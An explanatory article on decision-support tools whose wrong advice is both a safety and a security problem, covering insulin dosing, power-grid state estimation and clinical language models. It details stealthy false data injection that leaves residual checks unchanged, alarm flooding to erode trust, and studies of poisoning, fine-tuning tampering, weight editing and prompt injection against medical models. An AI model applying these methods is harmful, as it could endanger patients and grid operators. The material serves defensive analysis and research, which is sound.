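# Decision-support systems whose errors are both safety hazards and security risks

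## How a decision-support system can be both a hazard and a target

A decision-support system gives a person information, warnings or recommendations for a decision the person still makes. Examples include prescribing software that checks doses, collision warnings in cockpits and alarm summaries in power-grid control rooms. When such a system gives wrong advice, people can get hurt. Safety engineers study how this happens by accident, while security engineers study how someone might cause it deliberately. The two professions have mostly worked separately, with different standards and vocabularies.

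In a hypothetical case, a woman with diabetes wears a glucose sensor that reports to a dosing tool on her phone. The tool has a target of 6 millimoles of glucose per litre and recommends one unit of insulin for every 2 above that. Her true level is 5.5, which is normal, but the sensor has a fault and reports 14. The tool recommends four units, enough to lower her glucose by about 8, which is more than her true level. She injects them and passes out. The same thing would happen if the sensor worked perfectly but someone changed its reading to 14 before it reached the phone.

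Similar faults have occurred by accident in real devices. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US regulator of medical devices, covers three lots of the FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor. In July 2024 the manufacturer, Abbott, told customers to stop using them because a small number could read too high, which created a risk of severe low blood sugar. The notice lists two injuries and no deaths. A later recall covered Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that read too low, and the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* warns that users might respond by eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. Abbott reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with that fault, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026).

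### From the data to the action

*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides a clinical tool into three parts: a base of data with rules or a model, an inference engine that applies these to the patient's details, and a channel that presents the result to the clinician. In some tools, experts write the rules as IF-THEN statements; others use machine learning to find the pattern. Things can also go wrong before the data reach the base and after the result reaches the screen, so the full chain has six links: the source of the data, their transmission, the rules or model, the display, the person and the action.

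*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes the same chain in power grids. Meters at substations measure voltages and power flows and send the readings to a control centre. Software there works out the most likely condition of the whole network, which engineers call state estimation. Staff then use the estimate to decide, for example, whether to raise a generator's output.

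A decision-support system can receive wrong or incomplete data even when every instrument works. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital tool meant to get patients vaccinated after their spleens were removed. The alert relied on the patient's problem list, but the operation was missing from that list for 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy". An attacker can also corrupt the input deliberately by spoofing, which means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. A ship's satellite-navigation receiver can pick up such a signal and pass a wrong position to the tool that warns of shallow water. Jamming is cruder because it only drowns out the real signal.

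Noise can corrupt a message during transmission, or two hospital databases can get out of sync, so that the tool uses an old weight or prescription. An attacker can cause such errors deliberately through false data injection, which means feeding a system made-up or altered input so that it produces a wrong output. Liu and colleagues introduced the term for attacks on grid meters and their readings, but it applies equally well to the altered glucose value. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses transmission to illustrate how the remedies differ. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect damage from noise, but an attacker who changes the message can compute a new checksum to match. For the receiver to detect the attacker's change, the sender needs to attach a message authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

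Rules go out of date as medical practice changes, so a hospital that does not maintain them will get outdated advice. If the tool contains a learned model, an attacker can try data poisoning, which means planting false material in the data the model learns from or looks things up in. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), applies the term only to training data, and lists an attacker's control over outside material that a model consults as "resource control". Tools built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what the model reads to change what it does. This works because the model receives the designer's instructions and the untrusted material together in one input. For example, a referral letter could contain an instruction for a summarising tool to leave out the patient's allergies. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because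 the attacker acts through a document rather than through the user's own question.

When a control-room screen freezes, it keeps showing the last valid readings, so the plant looks stable to the operator. An intruder who can write to the screen can create the same impression whenever they choose.

The person using the system is supposed to catch errors that the earlier links let through, and sometimes does. Liu and colleagues concede that experienced operators may notice the anomalies their attack would cause. But people are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a nurse may see a patient sweating and trembling, both signs of low glucose, and still give insulin because the screen shows a high reading. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, because clinicians who get too many trivial warnings start to dismiss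 important ones too. An attacker can exploit either habit. A false glucose reading of 14 is unremarkable in someone with diabetes, whereas a reading of 45 would prompt most people to check with a second meter. An attacker who can set off false alarms can also train a crew to ignore alarms.

Correct advice can still lead to the wrong action. A resolution advisory is an instruction from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system to climb, descend or hold vertical speed, and a startled pilot may fly it the wrong way. In a hospital, someone with access to the pharmacy system could change an order after the doctor has signed it, so that the patient gets the wrong drug even though the advice and the doctor's decision were both right.

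### Hazard, threat and vulnerability

In safety engineering, a hazard is a system state that can lead to harm, whatever caused that state. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, counts "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" as a hazard, but treats "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as causes. A hazard must also be something the designers can influence. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a town, so the release is the hazard.

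By this definition, the only hazard in the invented case is that the tool recommends far more insulin than the patient needs. The faulty sensor and the altered reading are two causes of it. An analyst who starts from the hazard will look for both, and the *STPA Handbook* uses the same steps for safety and for security. If the analyst starts from a list of parts that can break, they will find the sensor but might not think of the person on the radio link.

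A threat is anything that could cause harm by way of the system. The *Cyber Threat* entry in NIST's online glossary covers any circumstance or event that could do damage through, among other things, unauthorised access, modification of information or denial of service. A vulnerability is a weakness that allows a threat to cause harm. NIST's *vulnerability* entry collects more than a dozen definitions from different official documents, and they differ on whether accidents count. Some mention only a weakness that someone could exploit to violate a security policy, while others include weaknesses that an actor or event may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". The broader wording suits decision support better. In the invented case, the vulnerability is that the tool accepts a single reading without checking its source or comparing it with anything else, which exposes the patient to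 both the broken sensor and the attacker.

Security engineers use a threat model to specify who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the process of producing one as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence. Liu and colleagues give an unusually explicit threat model, in which the attacker knows the current layout of the grid and can change the readings of some meters. They add that both conditions are hard to meet, because the layout changes often, normally only the control centres have it, and many of the meters are behind fences. A reader who disputes the danger can therefore identify which assumption is too generous to the attacker.

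A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put something into the system or change it. (NIST's *attack surface* entry also counts the points from which an attacker could extract data.) For the dosing tool, it includes the sensor, the radio link, the phone, the software update channel and the factory. Safety features can enlarge it. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same"), gives the examples of remote diagnostic interfaces and emergency maintenance passwords, which engineers add to make repairs faster but an intruder can also use.

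An attacker does not change the hazard but does change its likelihood, according to Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) in *Security-Informed Safety*. A manufacturer can estimate how often sensors fail by testing a few thousand of them, but no such test gives the probability that somebody will decide to alter a reading next year. That probability may also change as soon as a method of altering readings becomes public.

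### Where the usual contrast blurs

Safety usually means protecting the surroundings from the system, and security means protecting the system from its surroundings. Lin and colleagues instead distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. Zhao tabulates the consequences for engineering practice. A safety engineer provides failure rates and a record of which hazards the analysis covered, while a security engineer provides a list of threats considered and attack paths blocked.

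Distinguishing safety from security by the direction of harm works well for a boiler, which can explode, or a customer database, which someone can steal, but less well for a tool that only gives advice. With the altered glucose reading, the surroundings attack the system and the system harms the patient at the same time. An attack may also involve no break-in. A spoofed position signal or a planted line in a referral letter reaches the tool through its ordinary input channel, and the tool processes it as its designers intended. Leveson (2020) argues for broadening security beyond information security and keeping intruders out, and proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security.

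Lin and colleagues and Zhao want to keep the terms "safety" and "security" separate because the two fields use different tools, and people who blur the terms will choose the wrong ones. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since all of them accept that attacks can cause accidents. For advice tools, it seems sensible to keep one list of hazards and use separate methods for the accidental and deliberate causes of each. Wrong advice is both a safety and a security issue, but some problems are only one or the other. The theft of patient records need not alter any advice, and Lin and colleagues point out that a medical model can be secure against data breaches and still be unsafe because of built-in biases. Bloomfield and colleagues accordingly split the claim that a system is "safe and secure" into issues of security only, safety only, and both.

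Some languages use one word for both safety and security, such as *Sicherheit* in German and *anquan* in Chinese. Zhao argues that this causes practical problems, and gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers state that they have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs a version that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. If the review papers list this under *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete, and never ask for a threat model or proof that the signature check works. Zhao proposes calling security *anbao*, a word already common in diplomacy and public protection. English has separate words, but English speakers can make the same mistake if the safety and security departments each leave the problem to the other.

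### The form of an assurance case

Regulators in several industries expect developers to argue in writing that a system is acceptable. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety or security in a stated setting. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power all require explicit safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. The usual form goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim states what is supposed to be true, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why that evidence is a reason to believe that claim. Here is a miniature, again invented:

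- **Claim:** The dosing tool does not recommend insulin on the strength of a badly wrong glucose reading.
- **Argument:** Before any large dose the tool asks for a fingerstick reading from a separate meter, and it withholds its advice if the two disagree. The two devices are independent, so they are unlikely to be wrong together.
- **Evidence:** In 2,000 bench tests with defective sensors, the tool withheld its advice every time.

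A full case breaks the top claim into smaller ones until a test or an inspection can settle each one. Bloomfield and colleagues sketch a case for a device such as an infusion pump, with claims about the user's training, the configuration, the supply chain and how the device will cope with future events. One claim is that the pump the hospital receives is equivalent to the one that was evaluated. They say this is hard to establish when a manufacturer makes "small" changes to digital systems, and that it is particularly significant for security.

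In the miniature example, the claim can stay the same, but the argument fails if both readings pass through the same phone. An attacker who controls the phone can alter both to match, so the readings are no longer independent, as they were when the only concern was defects. The 2,000 tests still provide good evidence about defective sensors but none about the phone. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "security-informed safety" for the approach in which a safety case must also deal with deliberate causes of its hazards. They recommend writing the threat model into the case's description of the environment, which safety cases often leave implicit.

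### Kinds of evidence

The conclusion in such a case can rest on very different kinds of evidence. A mathematical analysis can show that an attacker with certain knowledge and access could get false data past a particular check, but not whether anyone has that access. A laboratory attack goes further because researchers make an actual model or device give wrong output, though they often give themselves access that an outsider would have to work to get.

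To find out whether a pilot or a nurse would act on a wrong output, researchers plant bad recommendations in experiments and count how many participants follow them. The participants know they are in a study and may meet more errors in an afternoon than in a year at work, so the percentages do not carry over directly to a ward or a cockpit.

Records of systems in daily use are plentiful and can show how often clinicians override an alert, and sometimes how often they were right to do so. Incident reports establish that a given failure has happened at least once in practice, which no experiment can do, but they are a poor source of rates. Calculating a risk per user from the 860 injuries that Abbott reported would require knowing how many people wore the affected sensors and for how long. Regulations and standards show what manufacturers must do, but they are only indirect evidence of what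 manufacturers have done.

A lack of recorded attacks is especially hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody tried, but an attack can also be mistaken for a device fault. If somebody alters a glucose reading and the patient collapses, the hospital will probably suspect the sensor first, and it will record the event as a fault unless an investigator also examines the phone.

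## Why checks that catch errors can fail against attacks

Most decision-support systems have some protection against their own errors. A pharmacist reviews the doses that software recommends, a control centre compares readings from different meters, and an alarm alerts the crew when something looks wrong. Engineers usually judge such a check by how often it catches accidental errors. That rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well the check will work against an attacker.

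### Average cases and chosen cases

Suppose a dosing tool gives a wrong recommendation in 1% of cases. In a trial with planted errors, the pharmacist who reviews its output misses 10% of them. If the tool's mistakes and the pharmacist's are independent, a wrong dose gets past the pharmacist in 1% × 10% = 0.1% of cases.

Independence here means that the pharmacist is no more likely to miss an error in the cases where the tool actually makes one. This is doubtful, because some patients are difficult for both. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 cases are routine and 2,000 are difficult. The tool is wrong in 0.5% of the routine cases and 3% of the difficult ones, which makes 40 + 60 = 100 errors, or 1% overall as before. The pharmacist misses 5% of errors in routine cases and 30% in difficult ones, which also averages 10% if the trial spread its planted errors evenly over all the cases. But 2 of the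 40 routine errors and 18 of the 60 difficult ones get through, for a total of 20, twice the number given by the simple product.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula. They apply it to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins, but it works equally well for a tool and its reviewer. Let $P(x)$ be how often case $x$ occurs, and let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the probabilities that A and B fail on it. The probability that both fail on the next case is

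$$\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average failure probabilities and the covariance measures how far A and B tend to fail on the same cases. In the example, the product and the covariance are 0.1% each. The covariance can also be negative, if each is strong where the other is weak, and then the pair does better than independence would suggest. (The formula still assumes that A and B fail independently on any single case.)

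An attacker can change $P(x)$. If they can submit only difficult cases, wrong doses get through in 3% × 30% = 0.9% of them, nine times the original estimate. If they can find one patient record on which the tool always errs and the pharmacist never notices, the figure rises to 100%, although neither the tool nor the pharmacist has got any worse. An attacker who can choose any case will choose the worst one. The risk in ordinary use is an average over all cases, so it can be low even when the risk in a rare case is very high.

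Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, since attackers control the mix. These measurements also limit how often two safeguards can both fail, even if their failures are not independent, because both cannot fail more often than the better one fails alone. In the difficult category, wrong doses can get through in at most 3% of cases, even if the pharmacist misses every error the tool makes. This limit holds against an attacker who can choose the category but not the individual case.

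Plenty of evidence shows that failures coincide. If two programs each failed once in 1,000 uses and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million uses. But Littlewood and Strigini report that failures were strongly correlated in experiments with separately written programs. The pairs were still much more reliable on average than single programs, so a second check was worth having.

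A human reviewer's errors can also depend on the tool's because the reviewer sees its output. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, model breast screening in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray for a specialist to examine. They split the specialist's failures according to whether the software has marked the cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses 10% of cancers, and the specialist misses 10% of the cancers it marks and 40% of those it doesn't. Overall, the specialist misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. If an attacker suppresses all the marks, the specialist's miss rate could rise towards 40%. It might stay well below that, because the X-rays that the software misses by accident are often hard for people too, whereas an attacker would also remove the marks from easy ones. The hospital's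 ordinary records cannot separate the effect of a missing mark from the effect of a difficult X-ray.

Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI model doesn't restore independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

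*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of models, even low ones, cannot determine how often all the models fail together, so this has to be measured directly. In its tests, all the models failed together on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions. These were ordinary exam questions, whereas an attacker who could choose the question would need only one that all the models get wrong.

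Whether a second safeguard makes an attack harder depends on whether the attacker needs separate work to defeat it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that direct traffic on the internet, any one of which should be able to keep the service going. A fire at one site barely affects the others. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server has 13 times as much work, but if all the servers run software with the same flaw, the attacker only has to find it once. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise expect security considerations to challenge the independence of safety barriers. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude that adding a different second system probably makes the whole significantly safer, but increases confidence in the safety argument less, because the size of the benefit is hard to establish.

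### Readings that agree with one another

Some checks compare a system's inputs with each other. Suppose three meters measure the power flowing through one line, each with a typical error of 1 megawatt. The control centre takes their average as its estimate and subtracts it from each reading to get the residuals. It raises an alarm if the squares of the residuals add up to more than 6, which happens by chance about 5% of the time. The line really carries 100 megawatts, and an attacker adds 30 to some of the readings:

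| Meters altered | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |
| First | 130, 101, 99 | 110 | 20, −9, −11 | 602 |
| First and second | 130, 131, 99 | 120 | 10, 11, −21 | 662 |
| All three | 130, 131, 129 | 130 | 0, 1, −1 | 2 |

The test easily catches a change to one meter. But when an attack changes all three by the same amount, the residuals do not change, and the estimate is wrong by 30.

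Altering two meters triggers an alarm, but the unaltered meter has the largest residual. A common way to clean up bad data is to discard the reading with the largest residual and run the test again. Here that leaves the altered readings, 130 and 131, which agree, so the control centre estimates 130.5. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) describes attacks of this type, which rely on the alarm to remove correct readings.

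Liu and colleagues proved the general result for whole grids. Let $z$ be the list of $m$ meter readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and $e$ the meter errors. In the simplest model,

$$z = Hx + e$$

The matrix $H$ depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, and it converts any state into the readings that state would produce. For the three meters, it is just a column of three ones. The software calculates the estimate

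$$\hat{x} = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W z$$

where $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters. It raises an alarm if the size of the residual, $\|z - H\hat{x}\|$, is above a threshold.

Now let the attacker choose any list of errors $c$ and add $Hc$ to the readings. Putting $z + Hc$ into the formula gives a new estimate of $\hat{x} + c$, because $(H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W$ multiplied by $H$ cancels out. The new residual is

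$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the old residual. If the original readings passed the test, the altered ones pass too, and the estimate is wrong by exactly the $c$ that the attacker chose. In the three-meter example, $c$ is 30.

No formula for the residual could distinguish this attack from a real change using the readings alone, because the altered readings are the ones the meters would show if the line carried 130 megawatts. Similarly, a prescribing tool that checks a patient's weight against their height and age cannot detect an attack that changes all three to those of another plausible patient. Dán and Sandberg, in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, note that power engineers had long known that residuals cannot reveal certain errors. Liu and colleagues showed how an attacker could construct such errors systematically,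 even with access to only some of the meters.

An attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always do this, whichever meters they are. For the three meters, $m - n$ is 2, so the attacker needs all three. In a large grid, a small number is often enough if the attacker can choose them, since each unknown quantity affects only the meters near it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of a standard test network with 1,122 meters, altering 10 meters was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a specific amount.

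The proof depends on the simple model, in which adding $c$ to the state always changes the readings by $Hc$. In the more accurate equations for alternating current, the change also depends on the grid's state at the time. An attacker then needs to know the control centre's current estimate as well as the layout, and *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) considers that estimate difficult to obtain in practice. Attackers who use the simple model instead are more likely to set off the alarm. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) disputes another common assumption, that the attacker can change every meter's readings, because outsiders rarely can and any altered readings have to fit the unaltered ones.

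One response is to protect some of the meters, for example by encrypting their messages. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, in the simple model, protecting a suitable basic set is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. According to Dán and Sandberg, the set needs $n$ meters, one for each unknown quantity, chosen so that their readings alone determine the whole state. Any error in the state would then show up in at least one reading that the attacker can't change. The three-meter example has one unknown, so one protected meter is enough. The clean-up procedure must also take into account which meter is protected, or it may discard that meter's reading when the other two agree on a different value.

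Real grids have many unknowns and few meters that can encrypt, so Dán and Sandberg also work out where to put a limited number of protected meters. For each reading, they calculate the fewest meters an attacker must alter to falsify it undetected. They then place the protected meters to raise the lowest of these numbers, or their average.

The operator can also change the grid so that the attacker's knowledge of $H$ goes out of date. Engineers call this moving target defence. Suppose the operator adjusts the equipment so that the third meter now reads 1.2 times the other two. Ignoring noise, the true readings are 100, 100 and 120. An attacker who doesn't know about the change adds 30 to each, giving 130, 130 and 150, but when the first two meters read 130, the third should read 156. The squared residuals sum to about 21, which is over the limit of 6.

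In a real transmission grid, the operator does this with devices that alter the electrical properties of lines. The adjustments can make generation more expensive, and an attacker may learn the pattern if the operator keeps repeating it. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, therefore trained a generative model to propose many different adjustments for the same conditions. In simulations on networks of 118 and 300 nodes, the model took at most about a tenth of the computing time of earlier methods. Other defences use an AI detector trained on examples of altered readings, but *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns that many of these protect mainly against attack patterns already seen, not against an attacker who designs readings to evade that particular detector.

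### Alarms that people stop believing

An attacker may not need to get past an alarm if they can set it off. Suppose a control room gets 100 alarms a month, of which 10 are true, and an attacker triggers another 900 false ones. The system still detects all 10 real events, so a test of its sensitivity would show no decline. But the share of alarms that are true has dropped from 10% to 1%.

The extra alarms do damage even if the staff trust the system as much as ever. If each alarm takes three minutes to check and the staff have five hours a month to do it, they can check 100 alarms a month. That used to be all of them, but it is now one in ten. If the staff can't tell beforehand which alarms are true, they will find one of the 10 real events on average.

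The staff will probably also lose trust in the alarms, and they may be right to. Checking an alarm is worthwhile only if the harm from missing a real event, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is true, is greater than the burden of the check. When 10% of alarms are true, missing an event has to be more than 10 times as bad as making a check. When 1% are true, it has to be more than 100 times as bad. Below these ratios, it makes sense for staff to ignore the alarm or turn it off, and the attacker has then disabled the system without breaking into it. Some pilots in simulator experiments ignored warning systems or turned them off.

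This attack requires little knowledge compared with the one on the grid's meters. The attacker doesn't need to know $H$, and the attack still works if staff discover that an alarm was false, because such discoveries wear down their trust. The calculation assumes that false alarms look like true ones until checked. It also leaves out the possibility that a sudden jump from 100 alarms to 1,000 would make people suspect a fault and call a technician. A slow increase would be harder to notice. If the technician takes the system out of service for repairs, the attacker has still succeeded.

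Some remedies for missed attacks make this problem worse. A second detector catches more, but Littlewood and Strigini count additional false alarms among its drawbacks. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every five minutes produces about 14 false alarms a day even without an attacker. The operator can reduce these by raising the threshold, but then larger changes to the readings go undetected. In the three-meter example with no noise, an attacker who controls one meter can shift it by up to 3 megawatts before the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold of 6, which moves the estimate by 1 megawatt. If the operator raises the threshold to 24, false alarms almost disappear, but the attacker can move the estimate by 2 megawatts. Liu and colleagues call attacks that use this tolerance "generalized" false data injection, and found that such attacks could introduce some error even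 when the exact version was impossible.

### Whether an attack has a probability

Safety engineers usually assess risk by combining how much harm an event would do with how likely it is. For random failures, they can estimate the likelihood from past experience with similar devices. Attacks are different because attackers respond to the defence. Suppose they can reach a dosing tool through its radio link, where 30% of attempts succeed, or through its software updates, where 20% do. So far, 80% of attempts have used the radio, so the overall success rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%. The manufacturer then secures the radio link, and only 1% of attempts on it succeed. If attackers carry on as before, the overall rate falls to 4.8%. If they notice and switch to the updates, it falls only to 20%. Fixing a faulty sensor, by contrast, doesn't make the other parts fail more often.

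Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue against treating probability as a direct measure of security risk. They say researchers have tried this, but the uncertainty was too great for any single number to be meaningful. They add that when nobody has attacked a system, the reason is often a lack of motive rather than means. Ten years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that the next year will pass without one, because a political dispute or a chance to make money can suddenly give someone a motive.

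Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probabilities, and compare the dispute to an earlier one about software. Engineers used to say that software failures were "systematic" and so had no probability, since a program with a bug fails every time it gets the same input. But nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so the failures look random to the user. An attack may be deliberate, but the system's owner also doesn't know when the next one will succeed. A probability in this sense expresses how strongly someone believes something, and doesn't require repeated trials. Littlewood and Strigini also ask what people who reject probabilities mean when they call a system "sufficiently secure".

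They concede that the estimates vary greatly in quality. Vandalism by large numbers of people produces plenty of data, and its future rate may be fairly predictable, but they consider statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" for a one-off attack by a hostile government. Once attackers discover a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it, so the time to the first successful attack is a poor guide to the time to the second.

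In practice, the two sides are fairly close. Johnson and Kelly accept probabilities for testing how sensitive a conclusion is to its assumptions and for deciding how much confidence an argument needs to provide. Littlewood and Strigini value them mainly for comparing designs and exposing an expert's reasoning to criticism. Using a probability to state a belief seems reasonable, but adding it to a measured failure rate seems risky, because the total would hide that part of it is a guess.

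Analysts can argue a good deal about security without estimating how likely attacks are. If one design is at least as good as another against every attacker considered, and better against some, it is the more secure choice however likely each attacker is. Analysts can also measure the effort an attack requires, as Dán and Sandberg do by counting the meters an attacker would have to alter. A third option is to work backwards from a risk that people already accept. Suppose accidental faults in a dosing tool cause one serious overdose per 100,000 uses, and an attempted attack would cause one 20% of the time. Attacks then add less risk than accidents do as long as there is fewer than one attempt per 20,000 uses. Analysts only have to argue about whether the rate of attempts is below that level, not estimate it exactly.

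Engineers can also specify the worst attack that the system must withstand. Nuclear engineers similarly design plants to survive the largest tsunami they consider credible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the security equivalent, a "design basis threat", which sets out the attackers to plan for and how they might interact with the system. Engineers can then make a conditional claim, such as that an attacker who controls the patient's phone but not the separate glucose meter cannot make the tool recommend a dangerous dose. A laboratory can test that claim without knowing how many such attackers exist. But someone still has to decide which attackers are credible enough to include, and that decision is a rough judgement of likelihood.

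## Laboratory attacks on clinical decision support

Researchers have tested many conditional claims of this kind on medical AI, usually by counting how often an attack gets a language model to give dangerous advice. Most of the experiments use general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude on written cases, not the products that hospitals use on patients. An attack's success rate can mislead on its own, because some models give the same bad advice without any attack.

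### Poisoned training data

A language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the open web. Nobody can check all of it, so anyone who publishes a web page may be able to put a false medical claim into a future model. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using The Pile, a public text collection popular with developers. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text gave more harmful answers than models trained on the original.

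In the experiment on vaccines, harmful content rose by almost 5%, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a news report. The researchers needed 2,000 false articles, which ChatGPT wrote for $5. These articles made up one token in 100,000 of the training data, but their share of the data on vaccines may be much larger. If one token in 10,000 is about vaccines, for example, the false articles make up a tenth of the data on that topic.

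The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, which are sets of exam-style questions with known answers. A developer who asks 1,000 questions from across medicine may include only a handful on the topic the attacker chose, so even a large drop in accuracy on that topic hardly changes the overall score.

Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program picks out the medical claims in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It flags claims that the graph doesn't support, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their tests. Because the program checks only the answer, it can catch accidental errors as well as planted ones. But it may also flag a treatment too new to be in the graph, and an attacker could try to alter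 the graph.

The researchers put the false articles into the collection themselves, so the simulation does not test whether a real attacker could get them past whatever cleaning the developer does.

### Tampering with an existing model

Many medical tools start from an existing model and adapt it through fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared poisoned fine-tuning with a simpler attack, in which the supplier of a tool adds a hidden instruction to every question. They wanted the models to recommend a harmful combination of drugs, advise against COVID-19 vaccination and order unnecessary scans. They took 1,200 notes on intensive-care patients, used 1,000 for fine-tuning and tested the models on the other 200. GPT-4o made these recommendations:

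| Recommendation | No attack | Hidden instruction | Fine-tuning on correct examples | Fine-tuning on poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The drug result is the clearest, since the model almost never made this mistake without an attack. The vaccine result is harder to interpret because the models' recommendation rates differed widely before any attack. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient and Llama-2 70B for only 8%. A hidden instruction reduced GPT-4's rate to 4%. A hospital that chose Llama-2 70B over GPT-4 would therefore have lost almost as many vaccine recommendations as one whose GPT-4 system was attacked.

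Benchmark scores did not reveal this tampering either. The version of GPT-4o that had learned to recommend the harmful drugs scored 80.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 80.8% for the version given correct examples.

The effect of Yang and colleagues' attack grew with the share of poisoned examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. Alber and colleagues needed a tiny share, but they measured a small rise in harmful answers, while Yang and colleagues were trying to reverse the advice altogether. To do that, an attacker probably has to control most of the fine-tuning data, or fine-tune a model and offer it for download.

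An attacker with access to a model's files may not need to tamper with its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes planting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this attack. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model still performed well on other medical tasks.

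Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning produced larger weights than clean fine-tuning, but a hospital could notice this only if it had a clean version to compare. Shrinking the largest weights cut the rate at which one poisoned model recommended X-rays from 100% to 72%, but was less effective against some other attacks.

### Hidden instructions in questions and images

Attackers can also change what a tool reads while it is in use. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), this kind of prompt injection is often more pressing than data poisoning for tools that look up documents or act on their own.

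Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a tension headache or nausea in pregnancy, and chose an unsafe treatment for each. Partway through the conversation, their software added text promoting this treatment to the patient's message, sometimes with invented studies or guidelines. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). In 108 conversations without an attack, they did so either one or four times (the paper gives both figures).

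After the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 69.4% of the attacked conversations. In the scenarios about opioid painkillers, they did so in 18 of 36 attacked conversations. But they also repeated mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of the 36 conversations without an attack, so the attack may account for only about 8 of the 18. The 108 trials are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they consist of 36 combinations of model and scenario, each run three times.

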